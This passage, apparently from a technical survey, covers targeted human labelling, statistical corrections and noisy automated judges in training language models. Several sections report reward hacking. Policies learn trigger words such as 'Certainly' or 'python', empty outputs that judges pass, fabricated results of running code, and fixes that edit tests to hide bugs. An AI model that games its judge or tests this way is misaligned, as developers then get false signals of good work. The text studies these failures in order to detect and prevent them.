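| 20%, chosen at random | 32.2% |
| 20%, where the model's answers varied most | 31.5% |
| 20%, by predicted benefit, with doubtful problems dropped | 37.1% |
| All | 41.1% |

Having humans answer a fifth of the problems brought no worthwhile gain, whether those problems were chosen at random or by uncertainty. On the other problems, training reinforced wrong majority answers, and it often collapsed.

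Wang and colleagues' own method, in the fourth row, uses two small classifiers. One predicts which majority answers are right, and training keeps the most reliable ones. The other predicts how much a correct answer would change the training algorithm's pushes on the model's attempts. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gives the same wrong answer ten times, the right answer four times and other wrong answers twice. Replacing the majority answer with the correct one moves the 16 pushes by a combined distance of about 7.5. If none of the attempts had been right, the pushes would all become zero, a distance of only 4. Humans label the problems where this predicted distance is largest, and training drops the remaining doubtful ones.

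Dropping doubtful problems seems to matter as much as choosing the right ones for humans to label. Wang and colleagues also tested a rule that used advance knowledge of which corrections would change the training updates most, but kept the majority answer for every other problem. It reached only about 35%.

### Choosing which responses to compare

A judge may put two responses at 50% each because they are equally good or because it hasn't learned which one people prefer. A label teaches it little in the first case but a lot in the second. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a reward model that can tell these cases apart. Beside its main scoring layer, it has an ensemble of 100 small networks that start from different random values and learn from the same choices. Their predictions tend to agree where the data are enough to learn what people prefer, and to differ otherwise.

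For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each network $z$ predicts the probability that a person would prefer response $Y$ to response $Y'$, and the pair on which these predictions vary most goes for labelling:

$$\arg\max_{Y,Y'}\ \text{Var}_z\left[p(Y \succ Y' \mid z)\right]$$

If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, but if half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, even though the average is 50% in both cases. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

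Fewer than 20,000 choices could match 200,000 collected offline from the starting model, partly because of this kind of exploration and partly because the reward model and the policy were updated frequently. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updated just as often but picked two of the 16 responses at random to compare. The difference between the two versions would show what exploration adds, but they present it only as curves on a graph, with no separate figure for either change. They estimate that active exploration produced gains of two to five times in earlier work.

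Earlier algorithms that updated frequently improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Adding a small positive number to every training signal prevented this.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would match a billion under offline training, a thousandfold gain. They extrapolate this from fitted curves, extending the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they used. They measured the tenfold gain, but the model that stood in for human labellers also scored the final policies. That model's choices exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model assumes, so real people may be harder to learn from.

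### Correcting the error rate

A developer who labels the 100 close calls finds that the experts reject 46% of them, although they would reject only 15% of all the fixes. Targeted labels can still give a fair estimate if every case has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Each labelled case then counts in inverse proportion to its chance. A case with a 5% chance stands for 20 cases, because on average 19 others like it went unlabelled. With $\pi_i$ as the chance of selection and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the experts reject case $i$ and 0 if they accept it, the estimated rejection rate over $N$ cases is

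$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits this *inverse-probability weighting* to Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952. A typical draw from the bug fixes might look like this:

| Kind of fix | Chance of selection | Labelled | Rejected | Weight | Estimated rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5% | 35 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
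| Close calls | 30% | 30 | 14 | 3.33 | 46.7 |
| Unfamiliar library | 30% | 30 | 12 | 3.33 | 40 |
| Edited tests | 5% | 5 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | | 100 | 29 | | 146.7 |

The experts rejected 29% of the labelled fixes, but the weighted estimate is 146.7 out of 1,000, or 14.7%, close to the true 15%.

The correction fails if some cases can never be selected. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) that the estimate then leaves out any errors in those cases. If fixes with edited tests could never be selected for expert labeling, the estimate would settle at 10%, however many labels the developer bought.

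Weighting also adds noise, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out. Each rejected fix with edited tests adds two percentage points to the estimate, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the draw includes one such fix or four. In this example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 3.8 points. Giving every fix a 10% chance of being drawn would have reduced it slightly, to 3.7.

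Prediction-powered inference can reduce the noise if the developer applies these weights to the gaps between the experts' verdicts and the judge's predictions. The estimate is most precise when each case's chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of its gap, measured as the square root of the average squared gap. With 100 labels, this would raise the chance for fixes with edited tests from 5% to 25% and give a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.3 for equal chances and 3.6 for the chances in the table. The table's plan, based on confidence and disagreement, does worse than equal chances because it selects too few of the cases where the judge is confidently wrong.

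Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found the same problem in real data. When they estimated approval of a presidential candidate from survey data, choosing people by the uncertainty of a poorly trained model gave a less precise estimate than choosing them at random. Their remedy is to set each person's chance of being chosen between the targeted chance and an equal one, using a first batch of labels to decide where between them. In their tests the mixture was essentially never worse than either extreme and sometimes beat both, as it does with the bug fixes, where averaging the two sets of chances lowers the standard error to 3.2 points.

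Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, are less optimistic about targeting. On three real data sets and one synthetic one, choosing cases at random, without regard to uncertainty, gave intervals about as narrow as an even mixture of random and uncertainty-based choice, and often slightly narrower. For measurement, random choice is therefore hard to improve on unless the developer has good evidence about where the judge errs.

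It is safer to use confidence to sort cases into bands and then sample randomly from each band, as Liu, Zou and colleagues did with the judge's scores. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of difficult questions. Taking equal numbers from every band gave a typical error of 4.56 points, because it put many labels in small bands. Labelling the same share of each band gave 2.46, nearly as low as the 2.41 from the best possible division. Equal shares were also nearly optimal in most of Kim's calculations. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8.

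Weights that help estimate how often the judge is wrong may not help train it. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved simple models such as linear regression, but was sometimes useless or harmful when they trained neural networks on few labels. A developer can therefore train the judge on unweighted targeted labels and apply the weights only when estimating its error rate.

### Labels with a guaranteed overall error

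Some developers would rather fix the error that the finished labels may contain than the number of labels to buy. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe a way to do this. The developer chooses a tolerated error $\epsilon$ and a risk $\alpha$, both perhaps 5%. The method promises that, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, no more than a share $\epsilon$ of all the labels in the data set will be wrong. In its simplest form, it works like this:

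1. Experts label a random pilot sample.
2. For each possible confidence threshold, the developer counts the pilot cases that the AI labelled wrongly with confidence above the threshold. This count gives an upper limit on the share of such mistakes in the whole data set.
3. The developer lowers the threshold for as long as the upper limit stays within $\epsilon$.
4. Experts label every case below the threshold, and the AI's labels stand for the rest.

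Suppose the pilot has 400 cases. With a threshold of 95%, the AI is confidently wrong on 12 of them, or 3%. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper limit of 4.4%, which is acceptable. With a threshold of 90%, it is confidently wrong on 16, or 4%, and the upper limit is 5.6%, which is too high. The threshold therefore has to be above 90%.

The guarantee holds even if the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, because the pilot also includes cases where the AI is confident. The quality of the confidence scores affects only how many expert labels the method saves. With $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ at 5% and GPT-4o as the AI, the method saved 14% of the labels for the political bias of news articles, 18% for misinformation in headlines and 28% for headlines' stance on global warming. With an image classifier on photographs, it saved 60%. A fixed rule that accepted any AI label with more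 than 90% confidence saved more on the global warming headlines, but left 10% of the labels wrong.

Using two AI models can save more expert labels than using either one alone. Candès and colleagues trained a router on a small labelled set to decide whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet should label each article for political bias, and to re-estimate the confidence in each label. This saved 42% of the expert labels, compared with 14% for GPT-4o alone and 8% for Claude alone.

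Mistakes the judge is confident about can use up the whole error allowance. A 5% tolerance allows 50 wrong labels among the 1,000 bug fixes. The judge is most confident about the 100 fixes with edited tests, but it mislabels 50 of them, so the experts have to label the other 900. If it had been most confident about the 700 routine fixes, where it makes 14 mistakes, the experts could have labelled only the other 300.

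The guarantee limits only the total number of mistakes, not which cases they fall on. If the experts label 900 fixes, all 50 remaining mistakes reward hiding a bug by editing the tests. The data set meets its 5% target, but a policy trained on it could learn to edit the tests. The guarantee also applies only to the data set the pilot came from, so each new batch of rollouts needs its own pilot.

### Sending comparisons to people or to AI

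Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, train a router that decides whether a person or a language model should label each comparison. They predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mixture of human and AI labels, and choose the mixture with the best prediction, rather than relying on the language model's confidence. This method chooses by predicted benefit, but for a whole data set at once. They need some comparisons with both kinds of label to make these predictions.

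*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to look for the AI's labelling mistakes. A language model first labels every comparison, and the reward model is trained on those labels. The method then ranks the comparisons by how far the reward model scores the labelled winner above the loser. Labels at the top fit the pattern the reward model has learned, while at the bottom the reward model scores the labelled loser higher, which often means the label is wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels at the very bottom and sends the comparisons just above them to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels plus the AI labels from the upper part of the ranking, and repeats the process.

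After people labelled 6% of a set of chatbot conversations, the reward model's accuracy was 89.6%, up from 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. After they labelled 7% of a set of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Relabelling everything with the final reward model and training on the result raised accuracy to 91.8% for the conversations and 89.6% for the summaries. A policy trained on the relabelled conversations beat the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to their filtering, which removed some noisy human labels.

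The same number of human labels on random comparisons brought only a small improvement, but that doesn't show how much the targeting itself helped, because the two methods also used their labels differently. The random version mixed its human labels in with the AI ones, while the full method also repeated each human label several times in the training data and left out doubtful AI labels. Without these two steps, five rounds of targeted human labels raised accuracy on the conversations from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, choosing cases carefully achieved little while many wrong automated labels stayed in the training data.

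### Confident mistakes and the random share

If the developer selects the cases where the judge is least confident, humans never see the ones it gets confidently wrong. None of the 100 fixes with edited tests would reach an expert under this rule, although they contain a third of the judge's mistakes. Selecting cases where several judges disagree doesn't help either when they all make the same mistake, as Kohli's nine judges did when they were unanimously wrong.

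Overconfidence is common in current models. Choi and colleagues tested eight of them on questions about images, and all were overconfident on average. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points for the best calibrated model, Claude Sonnet 5, and by almost 60 points for the worst.

To guard against this, Xu and colleagues ask people about a sample of less than 0.1% of the comparisons, or fewer than 100 in a data set of 100,000, before relying on the AI labels at the top of the ranking. This check would expose an AI that had misunderstood the whole task, but if 1% of the confident labels were wrong, a sample of 100 would include none of the errors about 37% of the time.

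The usual remedy is to keep choosing part of the sample at random. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a simple version that works with any targeted rule, which is to pick the next case uniformly at random with a small fixed probability and otherwise use the rule. Every case then has some chance of selection, so the weights can correct the error rate and confident mistakes can reach an expert.

One in 20 of the 1,000 bug fixes had edited tests and was wrongly passed. A developer who labels 20 fixes at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of these, and labeling 50 raises the chance to 92%. But random labels leave fewer for the cases already known to be difficult. A developer who labels 100 close calls finds about 46 fixes to reject, while one who labels 50 close calls and 50 random fixes finds about 30.

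This drawback can be temporary. Once an expert has rejected a fix because it edited tests to hide a bug, the developer can search for other fixes that edit tests and label some of those next. Half of these labels reveal a mistake, and each label reduces the judge's error about twice as much as a label on a close call.

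## How much error in the automated feedback training can tolerate

Training can succeed with a judge that is wrong a fifth of the time if its mistakes are random, but even a much more accurate judge can ruin a training run if the policy learns to trigger its mistakes.

### Random mistakes

Suppose the judge passes good answers at a rate TPR (the true positive rate, or sensitivity) and bad ones at a rate FPR (the false positive rate). If a pass is worth 1 and a rejection 0, a good answer earns TPR on average and a bad one earns FPR. The expected reward for being good is therefore

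$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Youden's $J$ is the share of good answers a judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. It is also the denominator in the correction of a judge's pass rate. A judge that passes 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones has a $J$ of 0.6. A perfect judge also has a $J$ of 0.6 if 20% of its verdicts are flipped at random, because 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones then pass. Only this gap matters, because comparing rollouts for the same question cancels any reward that good and bad answers receive equally.

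A smaller gap is harder to detect among random mistakes. With a gap 0.6 times as large, averaging the noise away takes roughly $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as much data. If $b$ is the share of outputs that are bad and $q$ is the share that the judge passes, the exact factor is

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{J^2\,b(1-b)}$$

When a judge gets 20% of its verdicts wrong, on good and bad outputs alike, one divided by the squared correlation between its verdicts and the outputs' true quality is 2.8 if half the outputs are bad and 5.9 if 90% are. In the second case, out of every 1,000 outputs, the judge passes 80 good ones and 180 bad ones, so most of the rewards go to bad work. The same error rate therefore does more harm on hard tasks, where more outputs are bad.

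Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a model of how such a judge steers training. On average, a good rollout gets a push that is $J/\sigma$ higher than a bad one's, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. In the simplest version of the model, with learning rate $\eta$, the share of bad outputs changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[b(1-b)\big]^2$$

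Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. Bad outputs gradually disappear if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, training has no systematic effect. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive $J$ changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training with a $J$ of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge. This is less than the fourfold increase in data that $1/J^2$ would suggest, because their mathematical model includes only the average change, not the random variation around it.

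They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. A program checked each solution with tests and then flipped some verdicts at random. After 1,410 steps, they measured how many of 594 new problems the policy solved on its first attempt, averaging over five runs for each setting:

| $J$ | Bad answers passed | Good answers rejected | Problems solved |
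|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction is as predicted in every row. The policy improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed at zero and collapsed just below zero. The collapse was larger than expected for a $J$ so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as failures even if they might have been right. They suggest this may have pushed $J$ down further.

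All the runs in the experiment stopped at the same step, when the noisy ones were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same level as clean training. The prediction also applies only when the reward is the only thing acting on the policy. Many developers add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. With this penalty, the model of Rad and colleagues predicts that training settles where the push from the reward balances the penalty's pull back. A lower $J$ weakens the push, so the policy settles at a worse level and more training doesn't help.

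A few human labels are enough to tell whether $J$ is well above zero. If experts label 100 random rollouts and judge half of them good, an estimated $J$ of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.15.

### When a better judge's score means a better expert's score

Many judges give scores on a scale, so there is no rate of wrong passes to measure. Ye and Benton derive a more general condition. Let $R_{\text{exp}}$ be the expert's score for an output $y$ on a task $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy produces it. A training step changes these probabilities, so the expected expert score changes by

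$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y \mid x)\,R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\right]$$

Now suppose the step raises or lowers each probability in proportion to the judge's *advantage* $A_{\text{judge}}$, which is the judge's score for that output compared with its average for the task. Then $\Delta\pi \approx \eta\,\pi A_{\text{judge}}$, and substituting this gives

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{judge}}\right]$$

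The judge's advantages average zero on each task, so the right-hand side is positive when the judge's and the expert's advantages are positively correlated. The expert score should then rise, even if the judge scores far too generously or gives its highest score to an output that isn't the best. For pass-or-fail scores, the covariance on a task is $J\,b(1-b)$, so the condition is again that $J$ is positive.

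The result holds only for small steps because it describes the outputs the policy currently produces. After many steps, the policy produces different outputs, and the judge and the experts may disagree about those. The derivation also assumes that each output's probability can be adjusted separately, but changing a neural network affects many outputs at once.

For example, suppose half of a policy's outputs are good and get 0.8 from the judge. Another 49% are bad and get 0.2. The last 1% are also bad but use a trick to get 1.0. If the experts give 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones, their scores and the judge's have a correlation of 0.97. Suppose training multiplies the probability of an output with score $s$ by $e^{ts}$ after $t$ units of time, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The share of good outputs climbs from 50% to more than 91% at $t=6$. It then falls to 48% by $t=20$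 and 11% by $t=30$, because the judge always scores the trick slightly higher than good work.

In Ye and Benton's own experiments, the expert's score sometimes fell in later rounds of training with rubrics even though the correlation was still positive. The correlation was more useful for choosing between judges built in the same way, since those that started with a higher correlation usually gave better results.

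### Experiments with noisy rewards

The most encouraging results come from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, the policy made 16 attempts, and there was a fixed probability that the training program would reverse the test results for all 16. They then scored the trained policies on 90 other problems, using the correct test results.

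Averaged over two late checkpoints, the clean runs scored 0.890 out of 1. The average score stayed within one percentage point of this at the tested noise rates from 5% to 20%, and was 1.4 points lower at 25% noise and 2.0 points lower at 30%. These are averages of three to six runs, and larger losses remain possible. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Training did not tolerate noise rates of 40% and 50%, which lowered the best scores during training by about 8 and 30 points.

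Reversing a whole group of verdicts is an unusually mild error. It reverses every training update from that group, so at a noise rate $p$ the average update is $1-2p$ times the clean one and still points the right way if $p$ is below one half. A mistake on one attempt also changes how that attempt compares with the others in its group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of verdicts on single attempts or single tests, the best scores of two models were 3 to 5 points below those from clean training. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but real judges' mistakes rarely cover a whole group, so developers shouldn't treat the 20% figure as a general allowance.

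Tolerance also depends on the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automated rewards. In one of them, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics set. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its training. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without *clipping*, the usual limit on how much one update can change the policy. When they restored clipping in a short test, noisy training recovered about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training method.

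### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the judge errs in each direction, the training program can allow for it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe two ways to do this. Their *backward correction* replaces each verdict $r$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a rejection) with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

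where $\rho_0$ is the false positive rate and $\rho_1$ the false negative rate. This is the epidemiologists' correction for an imperfect test, applied to one output at a time. For the judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a pass becomes 1.17 and a rejection −0.5. A good answer then earns 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0. These are the rewards that a perfect judge would have given.

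The *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate. It gives each passed rollout a weight of $\rho_1$ and each rejected one a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$, which here are +0.1 and −0.9. The weights average 0 for good answers and −0.6 for bad ones. The policy therefore learns by moving away from bad answers, which has the same average effect as moving towards good ones. This method doesn't divide by $J$, the step that makes the backward correction unstable when $J$ is small.

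Cai and colleagues had to apply both corrections after the step that compares rollouts within a group. That step subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would have exactly undone a correction made earlier. The corrections may add little, because even with uncorrected random noise the average update already points in the right direction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. That change can still matter when training includes a KL penalty, because it strengthens the reward's effect relative to the penalty.

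The gains with a real judge were modest. A rule-based program marked mathematics answers and often rejected correct ones because of their format. During training, Cai and colleagues sent a random sample of its rejections to a small language model and used the share it overturned to estimate the false negative rate. The forward correction raised the average score on six tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with using the rules alone, depending on the model being trained. The largest of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 41.1% to 43.1%. A developer could instead have experts check the sampled rejections, which would give a better estimate if the sample were large enough.

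Cai and colleagues also gave the corrections wrong error rates. The forward correction hardly suffered, but the backward one did worse when they overestimated the noise. In another test, they set the feedback to reject 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others, and to accept 20% of all bad answers. $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format, so the simple model predicts slow progress. But uncorrected training lowered a small policy's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. A positive $J$ therefore doesn't guarantee improvement when the errors depend on what the policy writes.

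### Mistakes that the policy can find and repeat

Two judges can have the same accuracy and the same $J$ but very different effects on training. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are good, and a certain phrase appears in 10% of the good outputs and 10% of the bad ones. One judge gives the wrong verdict at random 5% of the time. The other passes every output containing the phrase and judges the rest correctly. Its only errors are on the 5% of all outputs that are bad and contain the phrase, so it is also 95% accurate, and both judges have a $J$ of 0.9.

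The random judge passes bad outputs 5% of the time and good ones 95% of the time. The policy can't change these rates, so it can raise its average score only by getting better at the task. The other judge passes any output that contains the phrase. If adding the phrase is easier to learn than the task, the policy soon adds it to every output. Every rollout in a group then gets the same score, so the updates are zero and the policy stops improving.

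Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. The most harmful errors are those that a policy can find and reproduce. Random errors mostly slow training, though they can also lower the final result under a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

Researchers knew of this problem before they trained language models on automated verdicts. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2017 that false rewards in only a few situations can make an agent perform almost as badly as possible. Work on human preferences often assumed simpler errors, such as the random wrong answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) instead made the errors in preference labels depend on features of the behaviour being compared. In some settings, these errors badly degraded a method designed to cope with noisy labels, and a method without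 that protection often did better.

Egashira and colleagues tested the difference directly on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time and still track how many answers were right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with each version of the judge:

| Error added to a perfect judge | Effect on training |
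|---|---|
| Random flips at moderate rates | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Passes wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Passes anything containing "python" | Collapses almost to zero |

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. With "Certainly", the policy began with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote computer code and made up the result of running it, giving −33.054 instead of 79.637 for the sum above. Training rewarded this whole habit, so the policy lost its ability to do the sums. Gupta and Joshi report that it then solved 0.6% of them, compared with 85.6% after clean training and 64.3% with "Certainly".

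The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues report that training can collapse even when the judge passes very few wrong answers at the start. They also found that a judge that accepted near misses unevenly around the correct answer could cause a collapse, while a judge that accepted them evenly made more mistakes but only stopped progress. One likely reason is that a policy that moves toward the middle of an uneven range will miss the correct answer.

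The policy also has to come across a trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In these experiments, the damage depended on how common the trigger was at the start and how much extra reward it brought. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges that graded with rubrics, and policies never exploited two of the biases.

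Real judges have weaknesses of this kind too. Zhao and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that a single symbol or a stock opening could make a language model pass an otherwise empty answer. When they trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In a separate experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to produce empty outputs, which the judge passed.

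#### Persistent mistakes that did little harm

A judge can make systematic mistakes that give the policy nothing to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP problems. Five runs used the original tests for the reward, about three per problem, which reliably passed certain wrong programs. Another five used a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. The two versions were otherwise the same, and each run lasted 400 steps.

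The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the false positives were definitely faulty code. Many of the rest came from flaws in the larger test set. But on new problems, the policy trained with the weak tests was only 0.2 points behind, and Zhang's analysis makes a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. The false positives didn't become more common during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the policy new ones.

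This is probably because the weak tests had no loophole that worked across problems. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is useless for the next, whereas "Certainly" works everywhere. Zhang's result comes from small models and short training, and two other models of about the same size gave similar results. A more capable model might learn patterns in the tests that these models did not.

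Wrong answer keys fall between random errors and loopholes. Zhu and Kang, also cited in the survey, replaced correct reference answers with mistakes that the model itself tended to make. This lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all were wrong. The forward correction didn't help, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates. No correction based on average error rates can identify which questions have wrong answers.

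#### What this means for the human sample

When experts find false positives, developers need to know what those outputs have in common as well as how many there are. Twenty wrongly passed outputs that share an opening phrase are more worrying than twenty unrelated ones, because the policy can learn to use the phrase everywhere. Zhang's work also suggests that developers can do some of this checking before training. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones. The counts strongly predicted where training would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

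Occasional correct feedback isn't enough to stop the policy from using a trigger it has found. In the arithmetic experiments, training progressed slowly instead of halting early when a perfect judge scored every tenth step. The perfect judge had to score every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Experts who label one rollout in a hundred can't provide rewards that often. Their labels are more useful for finding the loophole so that the developer can close it in the judge.

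### Why wrong passes usually cost more than wrong rejections

A policy can repeat whatever earned it a false positive, but it can often get around a false negative by earning the reward another way. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the policies stopped using a common mathematical format when the judge rejected it. When the judge rejected correct answers in English, a policy learned to answer in Chinese.

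The training algorithm also makes wrong passes more harmful than wrong rejections on hard tasks. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a question are bad and the judge passes one by mistake. That rollout gets a push of +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each, so training strongly reinforces a bad rollout. Now suppose one of the 16 is good but the judge rejects it along with the others. All the scores are equal, so the policy learns nothing from the question. On easy questions, wrong rejections do more harm. If all 16 rollouts are good and the judge rejects one, that rollout gets −3.87.

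The two judges with a $J$ of 0.3 in Rad and colleagues' experiment illustrate the difference. The strict judge, which rejected 70% of good answers but passed no bad ones, brought the policy to 16.0%, while the lenient judge, which passed 70% of bad answers but rejected no good ones, brought it to 14.6%. When training started, only 12.8% of the answers were good, so only 17% of the answers the lenient judge passed were good, compared with all of those the strict judge passed. The formula for averaging noise away gives a factor of 3.7 for the strict judge and 19 for the lenient one.

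Rad and colleagues take this result as support for their theory, but the formula they cite predicts the opposite pattern, in which the policy's last remaining errors disappear faster when the judge never rejects good answers. The result and the formula are compatible because the formula applies only once nearly all outputs are good, and none of their policies solved more than about 21% of the problems. If 87% of the answers were good, the factors of 3.7 and 19 would swap. When the judge's errors are random, false negatives can therefore become the bigger problem as the policy improves.

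Wrong rejections can also do lasting harm. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of the answers rejected by a rule-based program were correct. Training with those errors corrected raised the average score from 51.8% to 54.5%. If the judge rejects an entire category of good work, the policy may stop improving in that category.

The choice of judge often determines which kind of error is more common. Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models used as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems in the survey, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, all four policies scored worse with a language model as the judge than with the rules. Qwen2.5-Math-7B,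 for example, scored 29.6% with the language model and 41.1% with the rules.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar problem when language models predicted whether code would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real test results. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the score the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one's passes were more often wrong. The evidence is suggestive, but each judge had only one run and the two differed in other ways.

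There is little direct evidence on how much harm false positives and false negatives each do. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but couldn't separate their effects because their method applied each error to a whole group at once. Turning every result in a group into a pass has the same effect as turning every result into a failure, because either way the scores are equal and the pushes are zero. The main direct comparison at equal $J$ is still the one by Rad and colleagues, who found a 1.4-point difference with one small model.

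The wider evidence also covers a narrow range of models and tasks. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and none of the studies examined how errors in judging long agent tasks affect training.

The reliance on Qwen matters because these models can improve even when the reward contains no information. Shao and colleagues found that completely random rewards, which have a $J$ of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test questions. A noisy judge can therefore look better than it is if the policy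 would have improved anyway. A developer can check for this by running the same training with random rewards.

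## How the feedback gets worse as the model trains against it

A judge can become less accurate during training even if nobody changes it. Its accuracy depends on which outputs it scores, and training makes the outputs it overrates more common. This can eventually lead to over-optimisation.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

The same thing can happen without any training. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes $n$ responses to a request and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Suppose the true quality of the responses follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The highest of 16 scores is then 2.5 on average. Half of that is quality and half is the judge's error, because picking the highest score favors responses the judge overrates as well as good ones.

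Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If $X$ is the true quality and $Z$ the judge's error, both following bell curves around 0, then the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

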